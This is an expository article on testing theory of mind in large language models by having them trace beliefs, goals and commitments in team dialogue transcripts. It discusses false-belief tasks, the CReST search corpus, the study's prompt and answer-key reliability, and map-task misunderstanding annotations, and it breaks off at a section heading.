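# Team dialogue as a test of theory of mind in large language models

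## Theory of mind, false-belief questions and talk within a team

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to other people and to use them to explain or predict what those people do. A driver uses it when she brakes because she thinks the cyclist ahead has not noticed her car. Psychologists often test this ability with short stories about a character who believes something untrue, and computer scientists have given the same kind of story to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025) proposed instead using the transcript of two people talking as they do a job together. The model has to work out from the transcript what each person believes, wants and has agreed to do.

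The term "theory of mind" comes from research on chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe another's mental states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach some bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She picked the right one on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought that she had attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the actor, but conceded that she might only have chosen what she would have done in the actor's place, and that this experiment could not settle which explanation was right. The two explanations are hard to distinguish when the observer and the actor have the same view of the facts, so a better test needs a case in which their views differ.

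### An object moved while its owner is away

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a case in 1983. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted it into a puppet play with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

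The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who points to the box has reported where the marble is without considering what Sally believes. The experimenter also asks where the marble is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story. Every child in the study answered these control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers passed both trials, compared with four of 20 autistic children. All 16 autistic children who failed pointed to the marble's real location, so they were not guessing.

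"Where will Sally look for her marble?" is a first-order question because it is about what one person believes about the world. A second-order question is about what one person thinks another person believes. Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya (2016), in *Second-order false-belief tasks*, analyse a version of the story in which Sally also peeks through the keyhole, unnoticed by Anne, and sees her move the marble. The answer to "Where does Anne think that Sally will look for her marble?" is still the basket, although Sally will now look in the box.

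| Statement | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| The marble is in the basket | True | False |
| Sally believes that the marble is in the basket | True | False, because she saw the move |
| Anne believes that Sally believes that the marble is in the basket | True | Still true |

The bottom row depends on what Braüner and colleagues call a principle of inertia: people keep a belief until they get information to the contrary. They found the same pattern in all four of the best-known second-order stories. In logical notation, the correct answer has the form *B*ₓ*B*ᵧφ, or "x believes that y believes φ". This is true throughout the story, while *B*ᵧφ, "y believes φ", becomes false partway through without x knowing. The child has to see that Anne is applying inertia to Sally, so the second-order reasoning contains a complete piece of first-order reasoning. Anyone who keeps a running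 record of people's beliefs relies on the same principle, because most events leave most beliefs unchanged.

Children usually pass first-order questions at around four and second-order ones one to three years later, according to Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*. They also addressed an ambiguity in the keyhole story. A child who wrongly answers "the box" may be reporting where the marble is, or what Sally believes, forgetting about Anne. To separate the two mistakes, they used a story about a piece of chocolate in which a third character later moves it again, unseen by the other two, so that each mistake gives a different answer. They tested 72 five- and six-year-olds, and only 17% of the answers were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% came from first-order reasoning, in which the child considers what one character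 believes but not what another character thinks about that belief, and 29% came from simply naming the real location.

A wrong answer to a false-belief question can also have causes unrelated to theory of mind. Bloom and German (2000) note that even a child who understands that beliefs can be false still has to follow two characters through a narrative, realise that Sally could not have seen the object being moved, and remember both locations.

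### What one "okay" can change

False beliefs arise in working teams without an experimenter having to create them. In *Are you with me?*, a companion study of team talk, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz describe how this happens. Something changes, and the team members who know about it update their picture of the task but don't tell the others, who are left, like Sally, with an outdated belief. Team members also want things and make promises, so a record of their beliefs alone would miss much of the purpose of their talk.

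Kowalyshyn and Scheutz therefore track three kinds of mental state. A belief is what a person takes to be true of the situation, the task or the team. A goal is an outcome that a person wants to bring about, such as finding the green boxes. A commitment is an action that a person has agreed to take, and it requires some sign of acceptance in words or behaviour, such as telling a partner "I'll check the next room". Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, similarly distinguish beliefs, desires and intentions, and describe intentions as choices with commitment. Because a commitment in Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's sense cannot stay private, as an intention can, it is in principle the easiest of their three states to look for in a transcript.

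Suppose a director with a map is talking over an audio link to a searcher inside a building. The director says, "There's a green box in the room on your left. We need it, so bring it out to the corridor." The searcher says, "Okay." If this is news to the searcher, "Okay" marks a new belief (there is a green box in that room), a new goal (getting hold of it) and a new commitment (carrying it out to the corridor). The director, in turn, now believes that the searcher believes the box is there.

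What "okay" conveys here depends entirely on what the director had just said and what the searcher already knew. If the director had stopped after the first sentence, the same "okay" would have marked a new belief and probably nothing else. If the searcher had also already seen the box, it would not have marked even a new belief. If the director had instead said "hang on, let me look at the map", "okay" would have meant little more than "I'm listening".

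Even after giving the full instruction, a speaker can't be sure what the listener has understood or intends to do. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) treats acknowledgments such as "yeah" and "uh huh" as evidence that listeners think they have understood. A listener may have failed to notice an utterance, noticed it without hearing it properly, heard it without understanding it, or understood it, and people can be wrong about which of these happened. A searcher who has the wrong room in mind will say "okay" just as readily as one who has the right room. A searcher may also understand an instruction but have no plan to carry it out.

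Readers will apply these distinctions differently. In one worked example that Kowalyshyn and Scheutz gave their models, the searcher asks whether the pair should be getting the green boxes, the director thinks so, and the searcher says "Okay." The sample answer records a new goal for the searcher but no commitment, presumably because nobody has asked for a particular action. It also records no new individual belief, though another reader could defend adding one because the searcher had to ask.

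### Shared mental models and common ground

Two terms from different fields describe what the director and the searcher have in common, but the terms differ in meaning.

"Shared mental model" is a term from team psychology. A mental model is a person's internal representation of a system, used to reason about the system and predict what it will do. Team members have a shared mental model to the extent that their individual models overlap or are at least compatible. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, drawing on work that John Mathieu and colleagues published in 2000, distinguish models of the task from models of the team, which cover who does what and how the members work together. Shared mental models let a team coordinate with less talk. For example, a nurse with a good model of both the operation and the surgeon can hand over the next instrument before the surgeon asks for it.

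The term "common ground" comes from the study of conversation. Clark's *Common Ground* (2025) defines it as all the information, from firm knowledge to mere assumption, that the members of a group take themselves to share. Beliefs that just happen to match are not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know, but neither knows that the other does. If she instead emails them jointly, her visit becomes common ground between them.

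Spelling this out in full leads to a regress. Both men believe that Betty is coming, both believe that they both believe it, and so on. Clark counts 30 statements for two people by the fourth level and more than 11,000 for a group of ten, which he considers implausible as a description of what goes on in people's heads. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that people can avoid the regress with only a shared basis, such as a spoken agreement, that indicates to each of them both the fact and that the others have the same evidence. Conversation constantly supplies such bases. Clark and Brennan use the word "grounding" for the process by which speakers and listeners establish, often with just an "okay" in the right place, that they have understood each other well enough for current purposes.

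Team members can have matching mental models without having common ground. Suppose that an experimenter briefs the director and the searcher in separate rooms and tells each of them that only green boxes count. Their mental models match on this point, but it is not yet common ground, because neither knows what the other has heard. An outsider could establish the match by questioning each person alone about the task. To find out about common ground, the outsider would also have to ask about second-order beliefs, meaning what each person thinks the other believes. Neither kind of agreement guarantees truth, since two people can agree on the wrong room.

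*Team Communication as a Collaborative Process* (Gervits, Eberhard and Scheutz, 2016) describes common ground as giving a team a mutual store of knowledge about goals, plans and perspectives, which its members often build up through dialogue. A transcript is therefore a sensible place to look for a shared mental model forming. But members can leave unsaid whatever they already have in common, so a team that works together smoothly may leave less evidence of a shared model in its transcript than one that keeps getting confused.

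### The proposal

In 2025, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz proposed a test in which a language model reads the transcript of a team at work and records, utterance by utterance, what each member believes, wants and has agreed to do, including what each believes the other believes. Researchers then compare this record with an answer key, and the model does well if the two match closely. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz published the study in 2026 in the proceedings of SIGDIAL, an annual conference on discourse and dialogue.

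They objected that multiple-choice questions and short stories, used in earlier tests, are static, whereas beliefs change during a real conversation and a listener has to keep track of them. In 2023, Ma and colleagues had already called for "situated" tests, which place the model itself in an environment where it perceives, talks to others and acts. They criticised existing tests for mostly treating the model as a passive observer. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's test is partly situated. The people in it have a particular job to do in a particular place, and what they say depends on what each can see, but the model only reads about it.

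They call the exercise a proxy task, meaning one that researchers measure in place of an ability they cannot measure directly. The Sally–Anne story is also a proxy. As Ma and colleagues point out, any test of theory of mind has to be indirect, because people have privileged access to their own mental states and everyone else must infer them.

Calling the task a proxy for theory of mind assumes that differences in score come mainly from differences in how well readers work out what other people think. The proxy would fail if a model could do well by a shortcut, such as copying each statement into the speaker's list of beliefs, or if a perceptive reader did badly for reasons unrelated to minds, such as not knowing the layout of the building. The term does not commit Kowalyshyn and Scheutz to the view that a high-scoring model understands minds as people do, and they write more cautiously of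 "ToM-like" behaviour.

It is also harder to write an answer key for questions about a real searcher's beliefs. The storyteller decides what Sally believes, but someone has to infer what a real searcher believes or ask him. An inferred key depends on theory of mind, the ability being tested.

In this test, a language model reads a transcript of situated team dialogue and writes a trace, a turn-by-turn record of each person's beliefs, goals and commitments. People can also write traces from the transcript alone, without video or a map. A model or person who works this way is a transcript-only reader. The answer key is the trace that researchers treat as correct. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz had people write theirs with the help of video, but researchers can also get a key by asking the participants themselves. The score depends on the number of discrepancies, the places where a field of the trace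 does not match the same field of the key at the same turn. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also used language models as judges to find these discrepancies.

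## What the model reads and what it has to write down

The dialogues in the test come from recordings that Eberhard, Nicholson, Scheutz and colleagues (2010) described in *The Indiana "Cooperative Remote Search Task" (CReST) Corpus*. They wanted natural speech between two people who needed each other's help and could communicate only by voice, as rescuers in a disaster area often must.

### A search with a faulty map

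The searcher explored six connected office rooms and the hallway around them, wearing a helmet with a cordless phone and a small video camera. The director sat in a nearby building, looking at a map of the rooms on a computer screen and talking to the searcher over a hands-free telephone line. Neither knew the place. *Team Communication as a Collaborative Process* analyses ten of the pairs and calls every director "he" and every searcher "she", whatever their sex, which makes beliefs about beliefs easier to follow.

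Each pair had eight minutes to deal with these boxes:

| Object | On the director's map? | What the pair had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cardboard box | Yes | Get the searcher to it and fill it with blocks from the blue boxes |
| Blue boxes | Yes, with mistakes | Empty them |
| Eight green boxes | No | The searcher reports where they are and the director marks them on the map |
| Eight pink boxes | Yes | In the last three minutes, put a yellow block in each |

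Eberhard and colleagues awarded up to eight points for each of the three colours. The seven pairs in their paper averaged only 13 points out of 24. The researchers deliberately added to the difficulty with a map that showed three nonexistent blue boxes and left out a real one.

The corpus later grew to 23 pairs and 40,083 words. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used the six dialogues that came with video from the searcher's helmet, which they needed for the answer key. These dialogues contain 1,142 utterances, between 147 and 241 each.

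The two partners have different information, so they easily come to believe different things. The director has the map, which the searcher lacks, but he can't see the rooms and doesn't know where the green boxes are until she reports them. After five minutes the experimenter interrupts him, adds the pink boxes to the job and starts a countdown on his screen. The searcher doesn't know about the added job or the countdown until he tells her.

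Suppose he sends her to one of the blue boxes that don't exist. He believes the box is there, but she looks around and believes it isn't. If she moves on without saying anything, he may keep believing the box exists and also assume she has emptied it. He then holds a false belief much like Sally's, although nobody has moved anything. If she tells him she can't find it, he has to decide whether the map is wrong or she is in the wrong room, and an outsider can't tell from her words which he has chosen.

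Second-order beliefs can be wrong too. In one recording, a searcher reports a green box in a room she calls the server room. The pair have never agreed on that name, and the director, who does not know which room she means, answers only "Mmm". If she takes this as a sign that he understands, she is wrong about what he believes.

Partners can also agree on something untrue. When another director relayed the new task, he told the searcher to put the yellow blocks into a yellow box. She questioned this, he replied that there were apparently more yellow boxes, and both said "okay". The experimenter had asked for pink boxes, and the pair scored nothing on that part of the task. An accurate trace would have to record that both of them had the wrong goal.

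### The instructions to the model

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz gave all their models the same prompt. They had tried several others, including some that assigned the model a persona, and kept the one that worked best in early trials. It introduces the searcher and the director and describes the director's map as "somewhat flawed". The model also receives the current utterance, the recent dialogue and a prior state of the world, which it has to update. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz do not describe the form of this prior state. If it consists of the model's own earlier answers, a wrong location at one turn could lead to more mistakes at the next.

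The warning about the map may give the model information that the people it reads about lacked. Eberhard and colleagues told each pair that the map showed where the blue boxes were, but they do not mention telling anyone that it contained mistakes. The model therefore has to keep the warning separate from its account of the director's beliefs, at least until he discovers a mistake.

In other respects the model has less information than the pair did. Both partners heard the original instructions together before the search, so the purpose of the blue and green boxes was already common ground. The prompt does not include the purpose of any of the boxes. One director told his partner that the new task was to place a yellow block in each pink box, without adding that the yellow blocks were inside the blue boxes, which she already knew. A model would have to infer the blocks' location from earlier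 dialogue, if anyone had mentioned it.

It is slightly unclear whether the models had any help with the building's layout. An appendix caption refers to labelled locations "as given to the LLM", but the printed prompt contains no map or labels, and Kowalyshyn and Scheutz write elsewhere that the models had to infer everything about the environment from the dialogue.

For every utterance, the model has to follow five steps:

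1. Identify the speaker.
2. Identify the dialogue act, meaning what the speaker is doing by saying this: asking a question, making a statement, making a request, offering, promising, acknowledging or greeting.
3. Identify the current state of the world.
4. Infer what each person now believes, wants and has agreed to do.
5. Give reasons for the updates.

The dialogue acts come with a hint that asking whether something is true suggests the speaker did not already believe it. The prompt asks for reasons but ends by forbidding any output except the finished record, so a model has nowhere to write them unless it reasons separately before answering.

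Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also limit the model to 13 "verbs" for describing a belief, goal or commitment. Seven are really prepositions ("at", "in", "near", "on", "right of", "in front of" and "across from"), and the other six are "holding", "connects", "get", "go", "turn" and "find". People who wrote traces by hand had to use the same list so that their traces would be comparable with the models'. The prompt tells the model to track the searcher's position and how much of the task the pair has completed. The list works well for position but is less helpful for progress, because it has no verb for putting a block in a box or marking a box on a map, though 16 of the 24 points depended on those actions.

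### "Yes" to a filing cabinet

The model's record of an utterance has nine fields, in addition to the speaker, the words and the start and end times. Any field can read "no change". The prompt contains two worked examples, and their sample answers amount to the following:

| Field | "Yes" to the filing cabinet | "Okay" to the green boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher believes | There is a filing cabinet in front of her | No change |
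| Director believes | No change | No change |
| Searcher believes that the director believes | There is a filing cabinet in front of her | No change |
| Director believes that the searcher believes | There is a filing cabinet in front of her | No change |
| Searcher has committed to | No change | No change |
| Director has committed to | No change | No change |
| Director's goal | No change | No change |
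| Searcher's goal | No change | Getting the green boxes |
| Common belief | Both believe that the cabinet is there | Both have the goal of getting the green boxes |

In the filing-cabinet example, the director has been guiding the searcher past a platform, round to the right and through an open door. She has just confirmed that she can see two cubicles. He then says, with a question in his voice, that there should be a filing cabinet straight in front of her, and she says "yes".

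Her own belief is the simplest entry. She says she can see the cabinet. She may have noticed it a few seconds earlier, but a belief in a trace can only be dated by the utterance that reveals it.

The director's belief does not change, presumably because he had already seen the cabinet on his map. But this conflicts with the hint about questions, which suggests that he did not yet believe it was there. "There should be," said in a questioning tone, falls between a statement and a question. In their coding of the corpus, Eberhard and colleagues label a very similar remark about four filing cabinets as an "align" move, in which a speaker checks that the partner is following. They code the "yes" that comes next as a reply rather than an acknowledgment, but the prompt's list of dialogue acts has no category for answers.

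The director learns what the searcher believes only when she says "yes", so his second-order entry belongs at this turn. The searcher could have inferred what the director believed as soon as he mentioned the cabinet, so another careful reader might have recorded her second-order belief one utterance earlier and written "no change" here.

Nobody has asked for an action or proposed an aim, so the goals and commitments don't change. The common-belief field repeats that both people believe the cabinet is there. For this field, the prompt requires only a belief that both clearly share, so the belief would also count if each had noticed the cabinet without telling the other. That makes the field closer to a shared mental model than to common ground.

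The director probably asked about the cabinet mainly to find out whether the searcher was where he thought she was, and her "yes" is good evidence that she was. The trace mentions the cabinet but not the room, although the model may have recorded her position when she confirmed the cubicles.

### "Okay" to the green boxes

In the shorter example, the searcher asks about getting the green boxes, the director says "I think so", and the searcher says "Okay". The sample answer gives the searcher a goal but no commitment. Whether that is right depends on the definition of commitment, and Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used two.

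The prompt given to the models defines a commitment broadly, as a person's agreement to their "responsibilities, actions, and expected contributions" towards a goal. In a later version of the paper, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz explain that they gave the human annotators a narrower definition, which requires explicit agreement to take a specific action.

The sample answer fits the narrower definition, because the searcher's "Okay" does not accept any specific action. The coding scheme of Eberhard and colleagues supports this reading, since it distinguishes an "okay" that accepts an instruction from one that only closes a question-and-answer exchange, as the searcher's does.

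Under the broader definition, a model could reasonably record a commitment. Someone who asks whether she is supposed to do something, hears that she probably is, and says "okay" has arguably accepted a responsibility. The sample answer discourages this interpretation, but the models had to infer the restriction from that one example, while the human annotators heard the definitions explained in a training session and could ask questions. Differences between the commitment fields in a person's trace and a model's might therefore come from their instructions rather than from theory of mind.

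Other cases are clear under both definitions. When the director said that the searcher's new task was to place a yellow block in each pink box, he named the action and who was to do it, and her "Okay" committed her to it. In the filing-cabinet dialogue, the searcher likewise commits to turning right by answering the instruction with "kay".

Even so, recognising commitments in a transcript takes some care. In the recordings that Eberhard and colleagues coded, 37% of the "okays" introduced the speaker's own next instruction or explanation. They judged whether an "okay" accepted a complete instruction or just meant "go on" partly by whether the previous speaker's voice had risen or fallen, which a transcript conveys poorly. They also used a single label for "I agree with you" and "I understand you", but only agreement makes a commitment. A searcher who silently turns right shows that she accepts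 the instruction, but only someone with the video can see her do it.

The belief fields in the green-boxes answer are harder to justify than the missing commitment. The searcher had to ask, but the answer records no new belief for her. Both second-order fields and the director's goal also read "no change". Yet the common-belief field has a new entry, which states that the two share a goal. It is hard to see how they could have acquired a common belief at this turn if neither acquired an individual one. Perhaps Kowalyshyn and Scheutz regard knowing what to do as part of having a goal, and assume that the director already had the goal. In the filing-cabinet answer, however, the common belief comes with new entries in three other belief fields, so the two examples show the model different ways to fill in the fields.

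The goal may come from a misunderstanding. In the CReST task, the searcher only had to report where the green boxes were. If "get" means "fetch", as it usually does, the pair has agreed to do something that nobody asked for. The trace should still record that goal, because it is what the searcher now wants to do.

### What the nine fields leave out

The director hedged by saying "I think so", but the sample answer presents this as a shared goal with no sign of doubt. A field holds a sentence, so a model could write that someone is fairly sure of something. But the prompt has no instruction to do this, and its fixed openings, such as "The director believes", do not encourage it.

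Confidence matters in this task because the director is comparing a map with rooms he cannot see. One director in the corpus mentioned two round, orange objects on his map that he could not identify, and said there should be a blue box next to them. The searcher said "yes". He must have become more confident about the box, and probably about her position too, but an answer modelled on the filing-cabinet example would record no change in his beliefs. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz write in their conference poster that reliable tracking of mental states will probably require "calibrated uncertainty", among other things.

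The format also makes it hard to show that a belief or commitment has ended. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tell the model to decide what to remove from the prior state as well as what to add, but they provide no field for removals. "No change" relies on the same principle of inertia as the false-belief stories, so a belief or commitment stays in force until a new entry replaces it. Once the searcher has turned right, her commitment to turn right is over, but the trace has no standard way to record this. "No change" can also mean either that someone still holds a belief or that they never had it, and a reader has to check the earlier entries to tell which.

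Some beliefs never reach the transcript, so no reader could infer them from it alone. When the experimenter interrupts the director to announce the new task, the director has a new goal at once, but someone reading only the two partners' words cannot know that until he mentions it. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge that their answer key contains such updates, which come from something one partner saw or did that neither mentioned.

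Finally, the record stops at second-order beliefs. After the searcher said "yes" to the blue box beside the orange objects, the director said "okay", which let her know that he had learned she had found the box. She now believed that he believed that she believed the box was there, which is a third-order belief. The record has no field for this, so a trace could easily show "no change" in every field for the "okay", even though it completed the exchange. The omission matters in practice because the searcher might well have repeated herself if the director had stayed silent. To explain why, a reader has to recognise that she was unsure whether he knew what she had found.

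### How this differs from tracking the state of a task

Dialogue state tracking is an existing method for keeping a running record of a conversation. A system that books restaurants, for example, might keep a list of the cuisine, the area and the number of guests, and update it each time the customer speaks. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz describe this work as typically concerned with the surface state of the task. They instead want a model of each person's mind, including second-order beliefs.

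For a CReST dialogue, a conventional tracker might record where the searcher is, which blue boxes are empty and which green boxes are on the map, with one entry for each fact. A single entry is not enough when the director sends the searcher to a blue box that does not exist, because the two then disagree about whether the box is there. A programmer could solve this by keeping a separate list for each person, which would be a step towards building a trace. The "server room" case would also require a record of what the searcher thought the director had understood, since the searcher may have been wrong.

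When the partners agree and understand each other, the extra fields add much less. In the filing-cabinet answer, all four completed fields contain the same fact about the cabinet. A program that tracked only the contents of the room could produce them by copying that fact and attaching the right names. It could even handle the imaginary yellow boxes if it recorded what the pair had said rather than what the experimenter wanted. Copying is not enough when the partners' beliefs differ, or when one of them is wrong about what the other believes. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz do not report how many of the 1,142 utterances fall into either group.

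## Answer keys built by outside observers

Whoever writes an answer key has to infer the participants' beliefs, just as the model does. The key may be unreliable, meaning that another observer with the same evidence would have written a different one. Researchers can measure reliability by having two people write keys separately and comparing the results. But observers can agree and still be wrong about what the participants believed, and checking for that requires evidence other than their own judgment.

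That evidence was video for the CReST dialogues. Researchers studying a map-reading task knew exactly how the two maps differed, and a team studying a building task could compare its records with the Lego structure on the table.

### Two students and 100% agreement

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz hired two undergraduates at $17 an hour. The students read the transcripts of the six dialogues, wrote traces separately, and then settled their disagreements to produce the transcript-only human trace. The procedure was then repeated with video to produce the answer key.

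Kowalyshyn and Scheutz report 100% agreement after discussion, but this figure doesn't measure reliability. Two people who have to settle every disagreement will always end up agreeing, whether they first differed on ten fields or on half of the roughly 10,000 that six dialogues produce. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz do not report the level of agreement before discussion, which would be informative.

Even that figure would need a correction for chance, because many fields in a trace read "no change". The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

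κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose each student writes "no change" in 90% of the fields, and we compare only whether they recorded a change, not what the change was. They would agree on 82% of the fields by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agreed on 90%, kappa would be only 0.44.

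Discussion catches slips, and one student may have noticed something the other missed. But the more confident student may win the argument without being right. When Eberhard and colleagues classified the dialogue moves in the same corpus, a third scorer settled disagreements, which reduces that risk.

It is also unclear who wrote the key. In their introduction, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz mention a pair of "naive" readers and "another pair" with access to the video, but their description of the procedure suggests that the same two students did both rounds. They write in one place that three people corroborated the key, and elsewhere that two did.

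Whether the same students did both rounds affects the comparison between people and models. If they did, they had already agreed on an interpretation of each dialogue before they watched the video. If they had misread an "okay" in the transcript, they could easily have misread it again, and the matching mistakes would have counted in the human readers' favour. If a different pair did each round, some of the differences between the human trace and the key would come from the change of people rather than from the video.

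The two versions of the paper also differ on how freely the students could write. In one, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz let them choose their own wording but restricted them to the fixed list of verbs. In the SIGDIAL version, the students worked in a "free-form manner without any templates", although a figure shows a format that people and models supposedly shared. With a looser format, someone has to decide more often whether two differently worded entries mean the same thing.

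### What a camera can show about a belief

The video showed the director's map, with a smaller picture in the corner showing the view from the searcher's helmet. Black lines on the map formed a moving cross, which Kowalyshyn and Scheutz describe as the searcher's current location.

That description may be mistaken. Eberhard and colleagues, who made the recordings, do not mention any device for tracking the searcher's position. They did use an eye tracker to record where the director was looking on the map, and eye trackers often mark a person's gaze with a moving cross. If this cross marks the director's gaze, it would usually be near the searcher, because he would be looking where he thought she was. It would be misleading when he had lost track of her, which is when a correct key matters most. This is only a suspicion, because the students could have noticed the problem from the helmet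 video, and someone may have added the searcher's position to the recording later.

The helmet video is better evidence, but it records what the searcher could see rather than what she believed. The camera followed her head, not her eyes, so a green box may be in the picture without her noticing it. She may also remember a box that is now behind her. Her actions, such as turning right when told to, are easier to establish.

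The students had little evidence of the director's beliefs beyond his words and his map. Suppose again that he sends the searcher to a blue box that does not exist, and she moves on without mentioning it. The video proves that the box isn't there, but it can't show whether the director has begun to doubt his map. A student who has just seen the empty corner must not let that knowledge affect what she writes about his beliefs. The Sally–Anne story tests for this mistake, and the students had to avoid it throughout six real conversations, with nobody to tell them when they had made it.

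The answer key is probably most trustworthy on the searcher's position and least trustworthy on second-order beliefs, because no camera could record what the director thought the searcher believed.

### Missing information and faulty inference

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz distinguish two reasons why a trace made from the transcript alone may differ from the key. One is missing perceptual information, when an update in the key depends on something neither partner mentioned. The other is faulty inference, when the reader drew the wrong conclusion from a transcript that contained enough information.

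In one of their examples, the answer key has the searcher in room 3, but the trace made from the transcript alone has her in room 2. A careful reader should have known she had moved if she had said "I'm going into the next room now". But if she had walked there in silence, no reader could have known, and the error would not be evidence about the reader's theory of mind.

The total score does not separate these cases. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest comparing models with the people who read only the transcript, rather than with a perfect score, because those readers lacked the same information. This helps, but people also make faulty inferences, so their score does not isolate the effect of the missing information.

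A more direct method would be to have someone mark each entry in the key that a reader could have inferred from the words alone, then score those entries separately. Another would be to give a model the video and see which of its errors disappear. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz considered using video but left it out because of the cost and because model providers didn't all support it equally well.

A mismatch can also arise because the key is wrong. It is hard to guess how common this is without knowing how often the students disagreed before their discussions.

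### Two maps and two parked vans

Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, asked a narrower question about which landmark each of two people has in mind when one of them mentions a landmark. They used the HCRC Map Task corpus, which Anne Anderson and colleagues published in 1991. In each of its 128 dialogues, an instruction giver describes the route on their map to a follower, who has to draw it on a similar map. Neither can see the other's map.

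Because the designers of the task drew both maps, an observer knows which landmarks each person can see. Of the 267 landmarks, about half are the same on both maps. Another 99 appear on only one map, and ten pairs have different names for the same thing, such as "cliffs" and "sandstone cliffs". The remaining 16 appear twice on the giver's map but only once on the follower's. The copy on both maps is always farther from the route than the one only the giver has, so the follower is likely to pick the wrong one.

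One of these duplicated landmarks is a parked van. Li and colleagues give a simplified example in which the giver's map has two parked vans and the follower's has only the lower one. The giver tells the follower to go to the parked van, meaning the upper one. The follower acknowledges this and heads for the lower one, and the giver says "No!" Before that correction, each had a false second-order belief, since each thought the other had the same van in mind.

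The corpus's original annotations could not represent this misunderstanding, because they identified landmarks by name and both vans have the same name. Li and colleagues instead gave each drawing its own label. For each of 13,077 referring expressions, such as "the parked van", they recorded the landmark that the speaker meant and the landmark that the addressee took it to mean. They reached the second of these through five yes/no questions, asked in a fixed order:

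| Question | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the speaker only asking or saying whether the landmark exists? | "Do you have a parked van?" | If yes, the reference is pending |
| Does the addressee's response show how they took the expression? | The follower talks about something else | If no, the reference is pending |
| Does the addressee take it in without signalling a problem? | "Pardon?" | If no, the reference is pending |
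| Does the addressee link it to a particular landmark? | "I don't have that" | If no, the reference is pending |
| Is that landmark missing from the addressee's own map? | The follower works out where the giver's van must be | If yes, both people get the speaker's landmark |

The annotator marks a reference "pending" if the two people have not yet settled what the expression refers to. If they have, the annotator compares the two landmarks and marks the reference "aligned" if they match or "misunderstood" if they differ. In the parked-van example, the giver isn't asking whether there is a van, and the follower responds, shows no confusion and links the words to a van on his own map, so they have settled the reference. It is marked "misunderstood" because the landmarks differ.

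A person reading turn by turn could not have known this when the follower said "okay". The annotator could, because it had the dialogue up to the end of the current stretch of the route, including the giver's "No!" Hindsight improves the key, but a reader who sees only the conversation so far can disagree with it without having made a mistake.

Hindsight helps only if a misunderstanding comes to light. If the follower had drawn his line past the wrong van and neither of them had noticed, the transcript would have looked like a success. The annotation rules can also hide misunderstandings, because once two people have agreed on what an expression refers to, the annotator can assume that they still agree unless somebody objects. The routes the followers drew might have exposed some of these misunderstandings, but the annotators used only the transcripts and the original maps.

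### How rare misunderstandings are

At first, 7.07% of the references counted as misunderstood. Many of these involved the ten pairs of landmarks with different names. For example, the giver might say "the old mill" when the follower's map had a "mill wheel" in the same place. Li and colleagues observed that people usually sorted this out quickly, so they counted the two names as one landmark. That reduced the misunderstandings from 924 to 239, or 1.82% of all references, with 72.1% aligned and 26.0% pending.

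The decision was sensible, but it shows how much an answer key can depend on a definition. The number of misunderstandings fell by three-quarters, even though the dialogues stayed the same.

The pending category also covers very different situations. In *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026) found that 1,604 of the 3,403 pending references were in expressions that only raised the question of whether a landmark existed. Such questions are a normal part of comparing two maps. In another 977, the addressee had taken in the expression but could not link it to a particular landmark, which is much closer to a real breakdown.

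Duplicated landmarks caused by far the most trouble:

| Type of landmark | References | Misunderstood | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same on both maps | 8,333 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Different names | 914 | 13 | 1.4% |
| On one map only | 2,878 | 93 | 3.2% |
| Twice on the giver's map, once on the follower's | 956 | 115 | 12.0% |

People usually notice when a landmark is missing from one map, because somebody says "I don't have that," but they usually don't notice a duplicated landmark, since each person can find something that fits the description. Duplicated landmarks account for 7.3% of the references but nearly half of the misunderstandings. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky also grouped the references to each landmark within a conversation. For duplicated landmarks, 37.0% of these series included at least one misunderstanding, compared with 0.9% for landmarks that were the same on both maps.

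Speakers could also lose their agreement on a duplicated landmark. In one dialogue, the giver's map has two places called "vast meadow", and the follower's has only the upper one. The giver mentions a meadow, meaning the lower one. The follower asks whether it is a vast meadow, the giver confirms, and the follower takes it to be the upper one. The follower then says the meadow is just below the blacksmiths and carpenters. According to the key, the giver then switches to the upper meadow, so the two are aligned. About 25 utterances later, the giver mentions a vast meadow again, meaning the lower one, and the key marks the reference as pending again.

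The entry for the giver's switch is open to question. After hearing the description, the giver asks whether the meadow is "huge big" and whether there is nothing else in that space. Li and colleagues interpret this as accepting the follower's meadow, but the giver could equally still be trying to work out what the follower is looking at. The key depends on how an outsider interprets a reply, even when the outsider has both maps and only has to decide which of two meadows the giver means.

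### A key written by GPT-5

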